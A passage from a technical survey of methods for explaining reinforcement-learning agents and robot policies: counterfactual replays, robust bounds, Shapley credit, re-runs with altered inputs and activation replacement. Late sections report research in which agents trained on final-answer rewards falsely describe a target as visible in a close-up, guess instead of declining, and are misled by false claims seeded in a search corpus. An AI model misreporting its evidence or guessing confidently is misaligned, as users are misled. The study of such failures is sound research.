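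Oberst and Sontag use the model to find episodes worth checking. They simulated 1,000 sepsis patients treated under a nearly optimal policy, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, and trained a new policy on the remaining data. Two standard evaluation methods rated the new policy higher than the old one, but it performed much worse in the simulator. Counterfactual replays overestimated the new policy just as much overall, but they identified the 10% of patients who had died and, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy.

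For one of these patients, the new policy stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low, yet all five replays ended with the patient going home. In the simulator, patients go home when all four vital signs are normal and treatment has stopped. The model had no glucose data, so it had learned that patients usually go home if treatment stops once the other three signs are normal. The replays were wrong about what would have happened to this patient, but they led to the discovery of this flaw in the model.

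Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use the Gumbel-max model to find the best alternative that changes at most $k$ actions in an episode. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest expected reward over the last $r$ steps, starting from state $s$ with at most $c$ changes left. If $a$ is the recorded action and $\tilde P$ gives the counterfactual transition probabilities for that step, then

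$$h(s,r,c) = \max\Big\{R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c),\;\; \max_{a' \neq a}\Big[R(s,a') + \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a')\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Big]\Big\}$$

The algorithm works backward from the last step. At each step, it compares keeping the recorded action with switching to the best alternative, which uses up one of the allowed changes. Unlike Dong and colleagues' search for better insulin doses, it carries over the chance events of the recorded episode. However, the result is only as reliable as the Gumbel-max assumption.

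### Reporting a range

An investigator can also report every answer that is consistent with the probabilities. In principle, this means checking every possible way to assign a next state to each combination of state and action. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are $10^{40}$ such assignments. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) proves that short formulas can replace this search. The limits for the two roads are a special case of these formulas. In the paper's five test environments, calculating the limits was 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model.

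The recommended bounds assume counterfactual stability and *counterfactual monotonicity*. Monotonicity requires that, under another action, the observed outcome does not become less likely and outcomes that were possible but did not occur do not become more likely. The Gumbel-max model can violate the second requirement. In one example, states 0, 1 and 2 had probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and state 1 occurred. From a different starting state, only states 0 and 2 are possible, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max model changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, making state 2 more likely even though it was possible and did not occur. Both assumptions together keep the probabilities at exactly 0.4 and 0.6, whereas without any assumptions each could be anything from 0 to 1.

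A narrow range can therefore come from the assumptions instead of the evidence. In the two-road example, if both roads share a single "late" state, stability alone narrows the range from 0–1 to certain lateness. The assumptions seemed to matter less in Lally and colleagues' tests, where they reduced the average width from 0.10 to 0.08 in a grid task with little randomness and from 0.65 to 0.55 in a version with more. But these averages exclude transitions with an upper bound of 0, so they can leave out outcomes that stability rules out entirely.

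Lally and colleagues also searched for policies that would do well under the least favourable causal model within the bounds. In the grid with more randomness, their policies had an average worst-case reward of −81, compared with −230 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model. This advantage was expected because they designed their policies to maximize the worst-case reward. When they instead averaged over many possible models, the Gumbel-max policy did better in a sepsis episode that had ended in disaster.

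Their 2026 follow-up, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, no longer assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly. It estimates a range for each probability from recorded episodes and calculates bounds that allow for both kinds of uncertainty. This table shows the average bounds on the return that a better policy would have achieved in 100 episodes of the grid task:

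| Episodes used to estimate the probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

The better policy's true average return is 333. More data narrows the range, but a gap of 138 remains even with exact probabilities, because the causal model is still unknown.

The same work finds the fewest action changes that guarantee a chosen expected return under every model within the bounds. In one episode, the agent walked into a fire. With one change, it would have avoided the fire in most cases but never reached the goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal more than 60% of the time, even under the least favourable model. Calculations based on the Gumbel-max model often gave too few changes.

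Recording some of the factors otherwise treated as chance, such as the weather, can narrow the range without extra assumptions. Suppose half of all days are wet, and either road gets the car there on time on 90% of dry days and 10% of wet ones. If the car was late on a wet day, the other road would have been on time with a probability of at most 0.11, but if it was late on a dry day, the range is still 0 to 1. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) uses background variables to narrow the range for numerical outcomes. At one end of its range, each case keeps its rank among similar cases, so a trip slower than 80% of those on the left road would also have been slower than 80% of those on the right.

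### Redrawing chance where the paths part

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, assume that chance is independent for each combination of state and action. Under this assumption, we can't learn anything about the right road from what happened on the left. They point out that any Markov decision process can be written this way, but that doesn't make it the correct description of a particular environment.

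The earlier traffic-light crash shows when this choice matters. The equations in that example specified that the crossing car would have been there whatever the agent did, and the misreading cost 9 points. Suppose an investigator knows only the probabilities at a red light. Driving on leads to a collision 30% of the time. Braking leads to a collision 3% of the time and to crossing without a collision 7% of the time. The table compares this case with the two roads, which share a single "late" state:

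| Assumption about chance | Chance that the right road would have been on time | Reward lost through the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 8.77 to 10 |
| Stability and monotonicity | 0 | 9 to 9.7 |
| Gumbel-max | 0 | 9 |
| Independence | 0.5 | 9.63 |

All four approaches lead to the conclusion that the misreading was harmful, because braking is much safer than driving on. For the two roads, the answer depends on the assumption.

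Li and colleagues divide credit for an episode's return among its actions with Shapley values. For each subset of actions, their software replays the episode from the same starting state:

1. At steps in the subset, it draws a new action from a comparison policy.
2. At other steps, it repeats the recorded action if the state is still the same as in the recording. Otherwise, it draws an action from the agent's policy.
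3. If both state and action match the recording, it reuses the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise, it simulates new ones.
4. It subtracts the return of the replay from the recorded return.

A weighted average over subsets gives each action's credit. The credits add up to the recorded return minus the return with all actions replaced.

In a small two-step game, the agent first chooses between a skill branch and a luck branch. On the skill branch, one of two final actions earns 1 and the other earns 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss on entry decides whether the agent earns 1 or 0, and the final action has no effect. The agent chooses at random at both steps, and this policy is also the baseline for comparison.

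| Recorded episode | Return | Credit for the choice of branch | Credit for the final action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, right final action | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Skill, wrong final action | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Luck, coin wins | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Luck, coin loses | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

The method correctly gives no credit to the final action on the luck branch. But it gives the choice of branch more credit after a lucky win than after a skilful one. Entering the luck branch did help in the episode with the lucky win, since the other branch would have earned only 0.5 on average. The credits for the luck branch average 0 only over many tosses, so the credit from a single episode still partly reflects luck.

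The independence assumption can make this worse. If the game tosses the coin after the final action, replacing that action also triggers a new toss. After a win, each of the two actions gets a credit of 0.1875, although the final action does not affect the odds.

An example in Li and colleagues' appendix has the same problem. The return is $100U + X$, where a coin toss sets $U$ to 0 or 1 and the agent chooses 0 or 1 for $X$. They give the action's effect as exactly 1 in every episode, which is correct if the coin falls the same way for both actions. But under their replay rule, the coin would be tossed again, so choosing 1 would get an average credit, compared with always choosing 0, of 51 if the recorded coin came up 1 and −49 if it came up 0.

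### Four criteria and a comparison policy

Li and colleagues set four criteria for assigning credit. *Causal admissibility* means that actions get no credit if they did not affect the outcome, and *causal power* means that they get some if they did. *Causal normality* means that an action gets more credit the more likely the comparison policy is to choose an alternative that changes the outcome. *Causal effect scaling* means that actions with larger effects get more credit. They judge that none of the earlier methods they consider meets all four criteria.

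They also present a proof that their own method does, but for causal power they overlook that positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose a car reaches its destination if it turns the same way at two forks. The agent turned left at both and always turns left at the second fork, while the comparison policy always turns right. Replacing either turn alone makes the car miss its destination, but replacing both does not. Each turn therefore contributes 1 if it is replaced first and −1 if it is replaced second, so both get a credit of 0.

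Causal admissibility depends on the assumption about chance. If the coin is tossed after the final action, and tosses under different actions are assumed independent, the criterion does not formally apply, because changing the action also changes the toss and so affects the outcome.

The comparison policy can be random behaviour, a fixed reference policy or the agent's own policy. Li and colleagues use the agent's own policy during training, which shows how much an action mattered relative to what the agent typically does in that state. This does not work for explaining an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, because the replacement is identical to the recorded action and every credit is 0, even after a disastrous mistake.

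In DoorKey, an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes 13 steps. When Li and colleagues compared the agent with a random policy, nearly all its actions got similar credit, because a mistake at any step could prevent success. Credit fell somewhat after the door opened at step 8. They also compared the agent with a policy that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls. The steps after the door then got almost no credit, because this policy would have taken them too. Picking up the key and opening the door got about equal credit in both comparisons. An explanation based on these credits therefore has to name the comparison policy.

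### Skill and luck over 100 steps

The SkillLuck task extends the choice between two branches to 100 steps. The first action selects the branch. On the skill branch, a single action near the end determines the reward, while on the luck branch the agent receives the result of a coin toss at step 2. All other actions are irrelevant. Li and colleagues add random noise to every reward and train agents with φ-PPO, a version of the common learning algorithm PPO that replaces the rewards with their credits. They compare φ-PPO with ordinary PPO, the older algorithm REINFORCE and eight earlier methods of assigning credit, running each condition 50 times.

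Without noise, several other methods matched or outperformed φ-PPO. Li and colleagues attribute its slight shortfall to replaying only one subset of actions per episode, which makes the credits imprecise. With noise of standard deviation 3, φ-PPO outperformed all the others, and PPO and REINFORCE failed. The total noise in an episode then has a standard deviation of nearly 30, while the best return on the skill branch is only about 0.5 higher than the average on the luck branch. A replay that changes few actions reuses most of the recorded noise, which cancels when the software subtracts one return from the other.

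In a related task where only the first of 100 actions matters and the noise is 10, φ-PPO succeeded in all runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO. It did less well in Combinatorial Lock, where the agent must make up to 25 correct moves in a row and avoid shortcuts that give a smaller reward immediately. No other method worked on chains longer than 10 moves, and φ-PPO did so only when it replayed episodes with large credits more often. Its performance still fell on the longest chains. φ-PPO needed fewer episodes than the other methods, but it did not reduce the total amount of simulation because it ran 16 simulated replays per episode.

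These experiments measure how well agents learn, not whether the explanation of any one episode is correct. Li and colleagues prove that, on average, their credits update the policy in the same direction as the ordinary return does. Errors that cancel over many episodes therefore do little harm in training, but they remain in an explanation of a single crash.

The method also requires a simulator that can restart from any state. Li and colleagues have not yet tested it on Atari games or simulated robots, and it would probably be less useful for continuous states such as a car's position and speed. If one action changes, the car may never return to exactly the same state, so the software would redraw all later chance events, including whether another driver speeds up.

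### From the action back to the perception

This method assigns credit to actions, so it falls on the action side of Saulières's two-part classification, which separates the effects of perception from those of action. If an agent drives a car through a red light and crashes, driving on may get a large negative credit whether glare hid the light or the agent saw it and ignored it. A correct reading of the light would have prevented the crash only in the case with glare.

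To credit outcomes to perceptions, the software would have to replace observations instead of actions. Li and colleagues' model has no separate variable for observations, because their agents see the full state. An extended version would need an equation for how the camera produces a reading. It would also need a comparison reading, such as what the camera would have shown without glare. The software would pass the comparison reading to the policy, which would choose the action. It would still have to compare the true states to decide when to reuse recorded chance events, since different states can produce the same camera reading.

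If the policy chooses at random between actions, the problem of the two roads also arises within the agent. Suppose the agent brakes with probability 0.5 for either of two readings. These probabilities do not show whether it would have braked in this episode if the reading had been different. But because the random draw takes place in software, the investigator can record the random number and reuse it with the altered reading to find the action that this agent would have taken.

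## Re-running the episode with altered inputs

Suppose glare makes a red light look green for two seconds and the car crashes. To find out whether the glare was to blame, an investigator can return a simulated car to the moment before the glare, correct the agent's reading for those two seconds, and let the agent drive to the end of the trip. This is a *closed-loop re-run*, because every later observation follows from what the agent now does. The effect of the altered input is the difference in the average outcome,

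$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{altered inputs}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{original inputs}]$$

where $Y$ can be the return, or 1 for success and 0 for failure. SVERL's game for outcomes also lets the agent act on partial information, but only in a single state. A re-run can alter any input for any stretch of the episode.

Some earlier work altered the agent's actions instead of its inputs. According to *RICE* (2024), StateMask learns at which steps a reinforcement learning agent could act at random without changing its final reward. This shows which steps matter, but not what the agent needed to perceive then.

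### Why the next action is a poor stand-in

Equal changes in action can have very different consequences, because a deviation from the agent's path can grow or shrink from step to step, as a learned model's errors can. Recording only how much an altered input changes the next action would miss these differences, though it would take much less computation than re-running the episode.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured whether small errors grow or shrink in twelve simulated manipulation tasks by altering one action slightly and comparing the result with an unaltered run. In most states, the growth rate was too small or too uncertain to classify. In the rest, errors grew more often than they shrank, and letting the policy react to the error rarely turned clear growth into clear shrinkage. Errors usually grew fastest at the start, so a test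 of only a few steps can exaggerate the eventual deviation.

A policy can even look insensitive to an input in a single-step test and still depend on it over a whole episode. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained simulated robot arms to imitate human demonstrations, with random errors added to the object positions that the policies received. Demonstrators steer towards the object, so the arm's own position offers a second clue to where the object is. The policies learned to combine the two clues and gave the position reading a weight of

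$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V + s^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the errors in the reading and $V$ is the variance of the errors in the guess from the arm's position. With errors of 12 mm, one type of policy gave the reading a weight of 0.25. Shifting the reading by 10 mm therefore changed the next actions as if the object had moved by only 2.5 mm.

This protection weakens when the policy controls the arm. A persistent false reading draws the arm towards the wrong place, and the arm's position then appears to confirm the reading. With all 15 policies that passed Malili's preset checks, the arm's aim shifted by a larger share of the false offset than one would expect from $\alpha$.

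In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a policy without body-sensor input reproduced recorded demonstrations about as accurately as one with it, but failed when it controlled the robot. When the researchers restarted its failed runs, the policy with body-sensor input succeeded in 94.4% of those restarted just before the grasp and 91.7% of those restarted at the grasp. The policy without that input succeeded in only 5.6%.

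Errors in single actions can still be a useful guide to a policy's overall quality. *WorldToken* (2026) compared 50 policies and found a rank correlation of −0.98 between their action errors on recorded data and their success rates. But these policies differed widely in size and training data, and the measure did not reliably rank policies of similar quality. Altering one input of one policy often produces differences as small as those between such similar policies.

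### Twenty pieces of a robot's run

Kim and Park (2026) use re-runs in *IMPACT-VLA* to divide credit for success among a robot's inputs at different stages of a task. They study OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that controls a simulated arm using a fixed camera, a wrist camera, body sensors and a written instruction. The policy learned from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the method would work for either because it only requires running the policy. The 30 tasks come from the Spatial, Object and Goal groups of the LIBERO benchmark.

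1. Record one successful run with all inputs intact.
2. Divide it into phases wherever the arm's movements change markedly. For each dimension of the action, measured in standard deviations, the software compares the average before a possible cut with the average after it:

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{n_L n_R}{n_L + n_R}}\;\left|\bar a_{\text{before}} - \bar a_{\text{after}}\right|$$

$n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of steps to the left and right of the cut. A cut requires $C$ to exceed 5. With 40 steps on each side, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations is enough because it gives $C = 6.7$, but a shift of 1 standard deviation gives only 4.5.

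3. Move each cut to the nearest step at which the policy receives new input. The policy carries out eight actions per observation, so a cut at step 43 moves to step 40.
4. Pair each phase with each input. Five phases and four inputs make 20 blocks.
5. Choose some blocks to replace, restart from the same initial state and run the task to the end. In those blocks, the policy receives an average camera image, average sensor readings or an empty instruction. In all other blocks, it receives what the cameras and sensors register in the new run, not the old recording.
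6. Calculate each block's Shapley value, with the blocks as players and the probability of success as the payoff.

Instead of testing every subset of blocks, Kim and Park draw 128 random orderings. For each one, they start with all blocks replaced, restore them one at a time, and re-run the task after each change. If $V(S)$ is the success rate with only the blocks in $S$ intact, and $S_\ell$ contains the blocks restored before $b$ in ordering $\ell$, the credit of block $b$ is

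$$\hat\phi_b = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\ell=1}^{128}\big[V(S_\ell \cup \{b\}) - V(S_\ell)\big]$$

Each run either succeeds or fails. If restoring a block turns failure into success in 40 of 128 orderings and success into failure in 8, its credit is (40 − 8)/128 = 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.05. Kim and Park also tested the estimate in artificial games with known answers, where 128 orderings gave an average error below 0.03.

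With $N$ blocks, each ordering takes $N+1$ runs, so the total is $128(N+1)$. The number of possible subsets is $2^N$:

| Phases | Tasks | Blocks | Runs with 128 orderings | Possible subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 1,664 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 9 | 16 | 2,176 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 2,688 | 1,048,576 |
| 6 | 5 | 24 | 3,200 | 16,777,216 |

This adds up to 77,568 runs across all 30 tasks. Kim and Park repeated the analysis with three other kinds of replacement, which brought the total to about 310,000 runs. Sampling makes the method feasible in a simulator, but it is still hardly feasible on a physical robot.

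In 25 of the 30 tasks, the input with the most credit changed at least once from one phase to the next. In the Spatial tasks, the wrist camera mattered most early on and the body sensors later. In the Object tasks, the fixed camera gained importance towards the end. In the Goal tasks, the instruction mattered early, and the wrist camera and body sensors mattered later.

The figure of 25 includes changes in ties, such as from a tie between two inputs to a lead for one of them. Of the 92 changes across all tasks, only 37 replaced the leading inputs entirely. Sampling error alone can also change the order of inputs with similar credits.

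### Removing the top-ranked inputs

A *deletion test* checks such a ranking by replacing the highest-ranked inputs and measuring how much performance falls. An *insertion test* replaces everything except the highest-ranked inputs and measures how much performance returns. Petsiuk and colleagues popularized both tests for image classifiers. Kim and Park apply them to the top one to five blocks and re-run the whole task each time. Their scores summarize the loss or recovery of success over these five steps, so higher is better in both columns:

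| How the blocks are ranked | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values over all blocks | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within each phase, other phases intact | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Loss of success when one block is replaced | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The full method clearly beats ranking by immediate changes in action. This is the most direct evidence here against using the next action as a stand-in, although the comparison somewhat favours the full method. The full method's credits come from re-runs with the same replacements as the test, whereas the other ranking is computed without regard to success.

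The full method is not clearly better than the version that handles each phase separately. Replacing one block at a time does about as well in the deletion test but much worse in the insertion test. It can miss redundant inputs, like the two cameras in the earlier driving example.

Insertion scores are low for every method. In a task with 20 blocks, five are only a quarter of the input, so even a perfect ranking might leave the robot unable to see for most of the run. The full method's top five blocks help more than the other methods' do, but the scores don't show that they are enough to complete the task.

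Kim and Park also tested whether dividing the run into phases was useful. For each version of the method, they replaced the input it ranked highest and measured the drop in success. The drop was 0.915 with the whole run as one phase, 0.931 with evenly spaced phases and 0.948 with phases based on the arm's movements. An investigator who only wants to know which input matters most can therefore skip the phases with little loss.

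### When a later input makes up for an earlier one

Shapley values average over many combinations, so they don't show whether two inputs need each other or can replace each other. For an early block $i$ and a later block $j$, Kim and Park calculate the *interaction*

$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_S\big[V(S \cup \{i,j\}) - V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S \cup \{j\}) + V(S)\big]$$

where $S$ is a random selection of the other blocks. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time with both inputs and never with only one or neither, the interaction is +0.9. If either input alone is enough for the same 90%, the interaction is −0.9.

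The interaction between an early and a later input is the later input's gain in success rate when the early one is intact minus its gain when the early one is not. The strongest positive interaction was between early images from the wrist camera and later readings from the body sensors. Among the 1,046 pairs with a negative interaction, the later input raised the success rate by an average of 0.025 when the early one was intact and 0.082 when it was not. The second gain is 3.3 times the first, but it had to be larger because Kim and Park selected these pairs for their negative interaction.

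Their follow-up is better evidence because they retested pairs with strong interactions using new combinations of the other blocks. The average interaction was +0.182 for 52 positive pairs, −0.066 for 38 negative pairs and close to zero for 60 control pairs. The negative interactions were real on average but less consistent from pair to pair.

A robot can recover from a lost input by returning to its original path or by completing the task another way. Kim and Park measure these separately. *Behavioural recovery* means the later input brings the arm closer to the path of the original run. *Functional recovery* means the later input raises the success rate after the loss, and by more than it does when nothing is missing. Suppose the success rate is 1.0 with both inputs, 0.95 without the later one, 0.8 without the early one and 0.3 without either. The later input then adds 0.5 after the early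 one is lost, but only 0.05 when it is present.

Among 29 pairs with negative interactions, functional recovery averaged 81.3% across tasks, and in 62.5% of cases it occurred without behavioural recovery. In the control group, the rates were 50% for behavioural recovery and 18.8% for functional recovery. An arm's return to its old path is therefore weak evidence that it has made up for the missing input. The behavioural measure also compares positions at the same time step, so an arm that follows the original path a second late counts as off course.

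Success alone can also be misleading. *DeRail* (2026) reports that robot policies with altered vision sometimes completed a task by accident, while failed runs with altered instructions could still contain recognizable attempts at a task. Watching a sample of the re-runs helps distinguish accidental success from a recovery.

### What the policy receives instead

No real camera would produce the average of thousands of frames from ten tasks, so the robot may fail only because the image is strange. Kim and Park compared this replacement with plain grey, blur and random noise. The block rankings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.82, and the top three blocks were mostly the same. But all four replacements are unnatural, so they could all distort the rankings in the same way.

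The replacement can also make a deletion test useless. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared six ways of ranking image regions for a breast-scan classifier. When they replaced regions with an extreme dark value, all six scored between 0.346 and 0.358 (lower is better), and a random ranking scored 0.355. When they blocked the regions inside the network, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. The extreme values apparently disrupted the classifier so much that it hardly mattered which regions they covered.

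Studies of the same robot policy disagree about how altering its instructions affects success. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) left the instruction blank and found a marked drop in success only on a group of longer tasks, not on Object, Spatial or Goal tasks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) used unreadable instructions and found success rates of 100% on Object tasks, 82–86% on Spatial tasks and 10% on Goal tasks. The results agree for Object tasks but not for Goal tasks, where the scene is always the same and only the instruction identifies the task. The difference may come from the replacement text or from the version of the policy.

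Giving the robot a readable instruction for another task in the same scene tests whether it follows the instruction, whereas a blank instruction tests whether it can do the task without one.

Empty text also has the drawback of shortening the input. *IG-Search* (2026) trains search agents by comparing their search results with replacement text. Agents trained with unrelated documents as the replacement averaged 0.430, compared with 0.403 for those trained with empty text.

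### Restarting from the same point

Kim and Park's phases come from one successful run per task, and the boundaries stay at the same time steps in every re-run. If a missing image delays the robot by 20 steps, it may still be reaching for an object when the "grasping" phase begins, so a replacement meant for the grasp affects the reach. Another successful run might also have different phases and different important inputs.

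Starting from a successful run also leaves failures unexplained. For a failed run, the investigator can replace the wrong reading with a correct one and test whether the agent then completes the task, as in the glare example. The re-run has to start before the error to show the error's full effect. If the car has already crossed the line when the reading changes, the re-run shows only what a correct reading would achieve from that point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, call this a direct effect, given the current state of the world.

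They also show how a restart can go wrong unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, and continued from each using a fixed rule for choosing actions. Runs restored from the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers, so tools failed at different steps than in the original run. Restoring that position removed every difference. Comparing only the final results would have missed the problem because they were the same in every run.

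*RESCUE* (2026) includes a suitable check for robots. Before interpreting altered runs, the researchers turn off random disturbances and confirm that restarting with unaltered inputs reproduces the original run.

Re-running an agent that chooses its actions at random requires another control. Suppose an agent fails because of a bad choice at step 5, which it makes half the time. Redoing an irrelevant choice at step 2 will appear to prevent the failure in half the runs, because the agent also makes the choice at step 5 again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, therefore looks for the last step at which a new choice still changes the outcome, but has tested this rule only on artificial examples. *ReplayRCA* (2026) instead uses a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action and continues from there. An altered action gets credit only if it succeeds more often than the placebo.

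Without a simulator, a learned model of the environment might be enough to re-run an episode. *ProWorld* (2026) generates the camera views that a robot policy would see. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, success rates in the generated runs had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones. The model overestimated weak policies, and its fitted line puts a policy with a real success rate of 20% at about 27%. A good match on ordinary runs also does not show that the model can predict what happens after someone alters an input.

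### False close-ups and copied claims

Language-model agents receive much of their information from tools, such as a search engine or a function that enlarges part of an image. An investigator can replace these results during a run without simulating any physics. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, did this with six models that can request close-ups of an image before answering a question about it. Whenever a model asked for one, they returned a close-up of the same size from a random part of the image. These are the results on one set of questions:

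| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with real close-ups | Correct with false close-ups | Runs that reached the request limit, false close-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
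| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes requests close-ups but performs equally well when given false ones. Mini-o3 often detects that a close-up doesn't match its request and keeps making requests until it runs out of attempts. Forcing the models to answer at that point recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

False close-ups lower Mini-o3's accuracy by 64 percentage points, while real ones raise it by only 5.5 points over having no tool. The 64-point drop measures the harm from false evidence, not the benefit of true evidence. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) separates these effects by adding a condition in which the agent receives no evidence, and finds that persistently misleading results can leave an agent worse off than receiving no results.

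Wang and colleagues also replaced single close-ups and measured the immediate change in the model's confidence in the right answer relative to the strongest wrong one. A real close-up raised this by 0.053 more than a false one for DeepEyes and by 0.063 more for Mini-o3. Despite these similar immediate effects, false close-ups throughout a run ruin Mini-o3's performance but do not harm DeepEyes's. The two tests differ in how many close-ups they replace, but the immediate effect does not predict the difference in outcome. Conversely, when *CodeV* (2025) altered the images returned to its own model, the model's reasoning and next requests changed, but its final answer often did not.

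Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. A correct answer then gets the same reward whether or not the model used the close-up. They have not tested this by training models with different rewards. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) found a related pattern in a model followed through such training. Its accuracy without tools improved, but its outputs increasingly described the target as visible in the close-up, whatever the close-up showed, and the rate of false claims rose to 100%.

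Search agents can fail because a false result stops them from looking further. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) studied agents that search Wikipedia, including several trained by reinforcement learning. They added eight reworded copies of a false claim to the collection and left the true source in place. Between 58% and 73% of previously correct answers changed to the false one. Search-R1, one of the trained agents, also searched less often, about 1.9 times per question instead of 2.5.

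Yang and colleagues trained another agent with rewards for exact answers. As the number of false copies rose from one to eight, the share of its runs that reached the true source fell from 72% to 31%. With eight copies, it adopted the false claim in 34% of the runs that found the source and 82% of those that did not. This suggests that the copies mislead the agent mainly by keeping it from finding the source, although questions that are easier to answer may also have sources that are easier to find. Allowing more searches did not alone solve the problem, because the copies still filled the top search results.

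Reinforcement learning also made the agent less likely to decline to answer when the true source was deleted. It declined 47% of these questions before training and only 3–14% afterwards. An investigator who deletes a document and sees that the agent still answers therefore can't conclude that it had other evidence, because it may be guessing.

A document can also matter without containing any part of the answer. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) removed one document at a time from what a search agent had read and re-ran the search from that point in *Bridge Evidence*. Their agent followed written instructions and had not been trained to search with reinforcement learning. One question was which party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. The first useful document gave only the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but without it the agent would not have known whom to look up next.

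Across 23,322 removals, a document's effect on the search was almost uncorrelated with how much it helped a model answer the question directly (−0.026). Mukhopadhyay and colleagues classify 35.7% of the documents as useful to the search but not to a direct answer. That share is probably too high, because it includes any document whose removal made the search even slightly worse on their combined score, and the final answers were on average slightly better after a removal. Some of these differences may be accidents of re-running the agent with a different text. Removing documents clearly irrelevant to the question would show how often such accidents occur.

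## Following the signal inside the network from input to action

Altering a camera image can show that a red light makes a car brake, but not which of the numbers computed inside the network carries the light's colour to the brakes. Identifying that number would help to predict behaviour in untested situations. For example, if a red shop sign raises the same number, the car may brake for the sign too.

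### Reading a quantity and overwriting it

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict some quantity from them. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether the light is red, that layer contains information about the light. But later layers may not use that information, so a probe can't show whether it affects the agent's actions.

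*Activation replacement* tests whether a network's later layers use the information in certain activations. The investigator runs the network on one frame, saves some activations, and copies them over the corresponding activations while the network processes another frame. The later layers then compute an action as usual. If the action changes, the later layers use something that differed between the two sets of activations.

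Let $o$ be a frame with a green light and $o'$ the same frame with a red one. Let $m(o)$ be an internal quantity, and let $g(o,m)$ be the action when the investigator sets that quantity to $m$. Three findings together show that the quantity *mediates* the light's effect, meaning that it passes the effect on:

1. Changing the light changes the quantity, so $m(o')$ differs from $m(o)$.
2. Changing the quantity alone changes the action, so $g(o,m(o'))$ differs from $g(o,m(o))$.
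3. Blocking the quantity, by holding it at $m(o)$ while the light turns red, removes some or all of the light's effect on the action.

Suppose an agent's network has three internal quantities, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, each equal to 1 for a red light and 0 for a green one. The agent brakes at $3h_1 + h_3$ metres per second squared, which is 4 for red and 0 for green.

| Quantity overwritten | Can a probe read the light from it? | Braking at green, with the quantity's red value | Braking at red, with the quantity's green value |
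|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | Yes | 0 | 4 |
| $h_3$ | Yes | 1 | 3 |

Probing can't distinguish $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, but overwriting them shows that $h_1$ carries three quarters of the effect, $h_3$ the rest, and $h_2$ none.

The second and third tests can give different results. If the network instead brakes at 4 whenever $h_1$ or $h_3$ is 1, giving either one its red value at a green light produces full braking. Blocking either one at a red light doesn't change the braking, because the other still triggers it. As with the two cameras in the earlier example, the investigator has to block both together to see an effect.

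### A past frame that the network stores

*Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) used both tools on Octo-Small, a robot policy that receives the current camera frame and the previous one. Like the other robot policies below, it learned from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. A probe could partly reconstruct the previous scene from the activations for the previous frame, explaining about 40% of the variance at layer 4 and more than 30% in every later layer. Nearly all of this information was also in the current frame. The best of 81 probes explained only 2% of the variance that the current frame did not predict.

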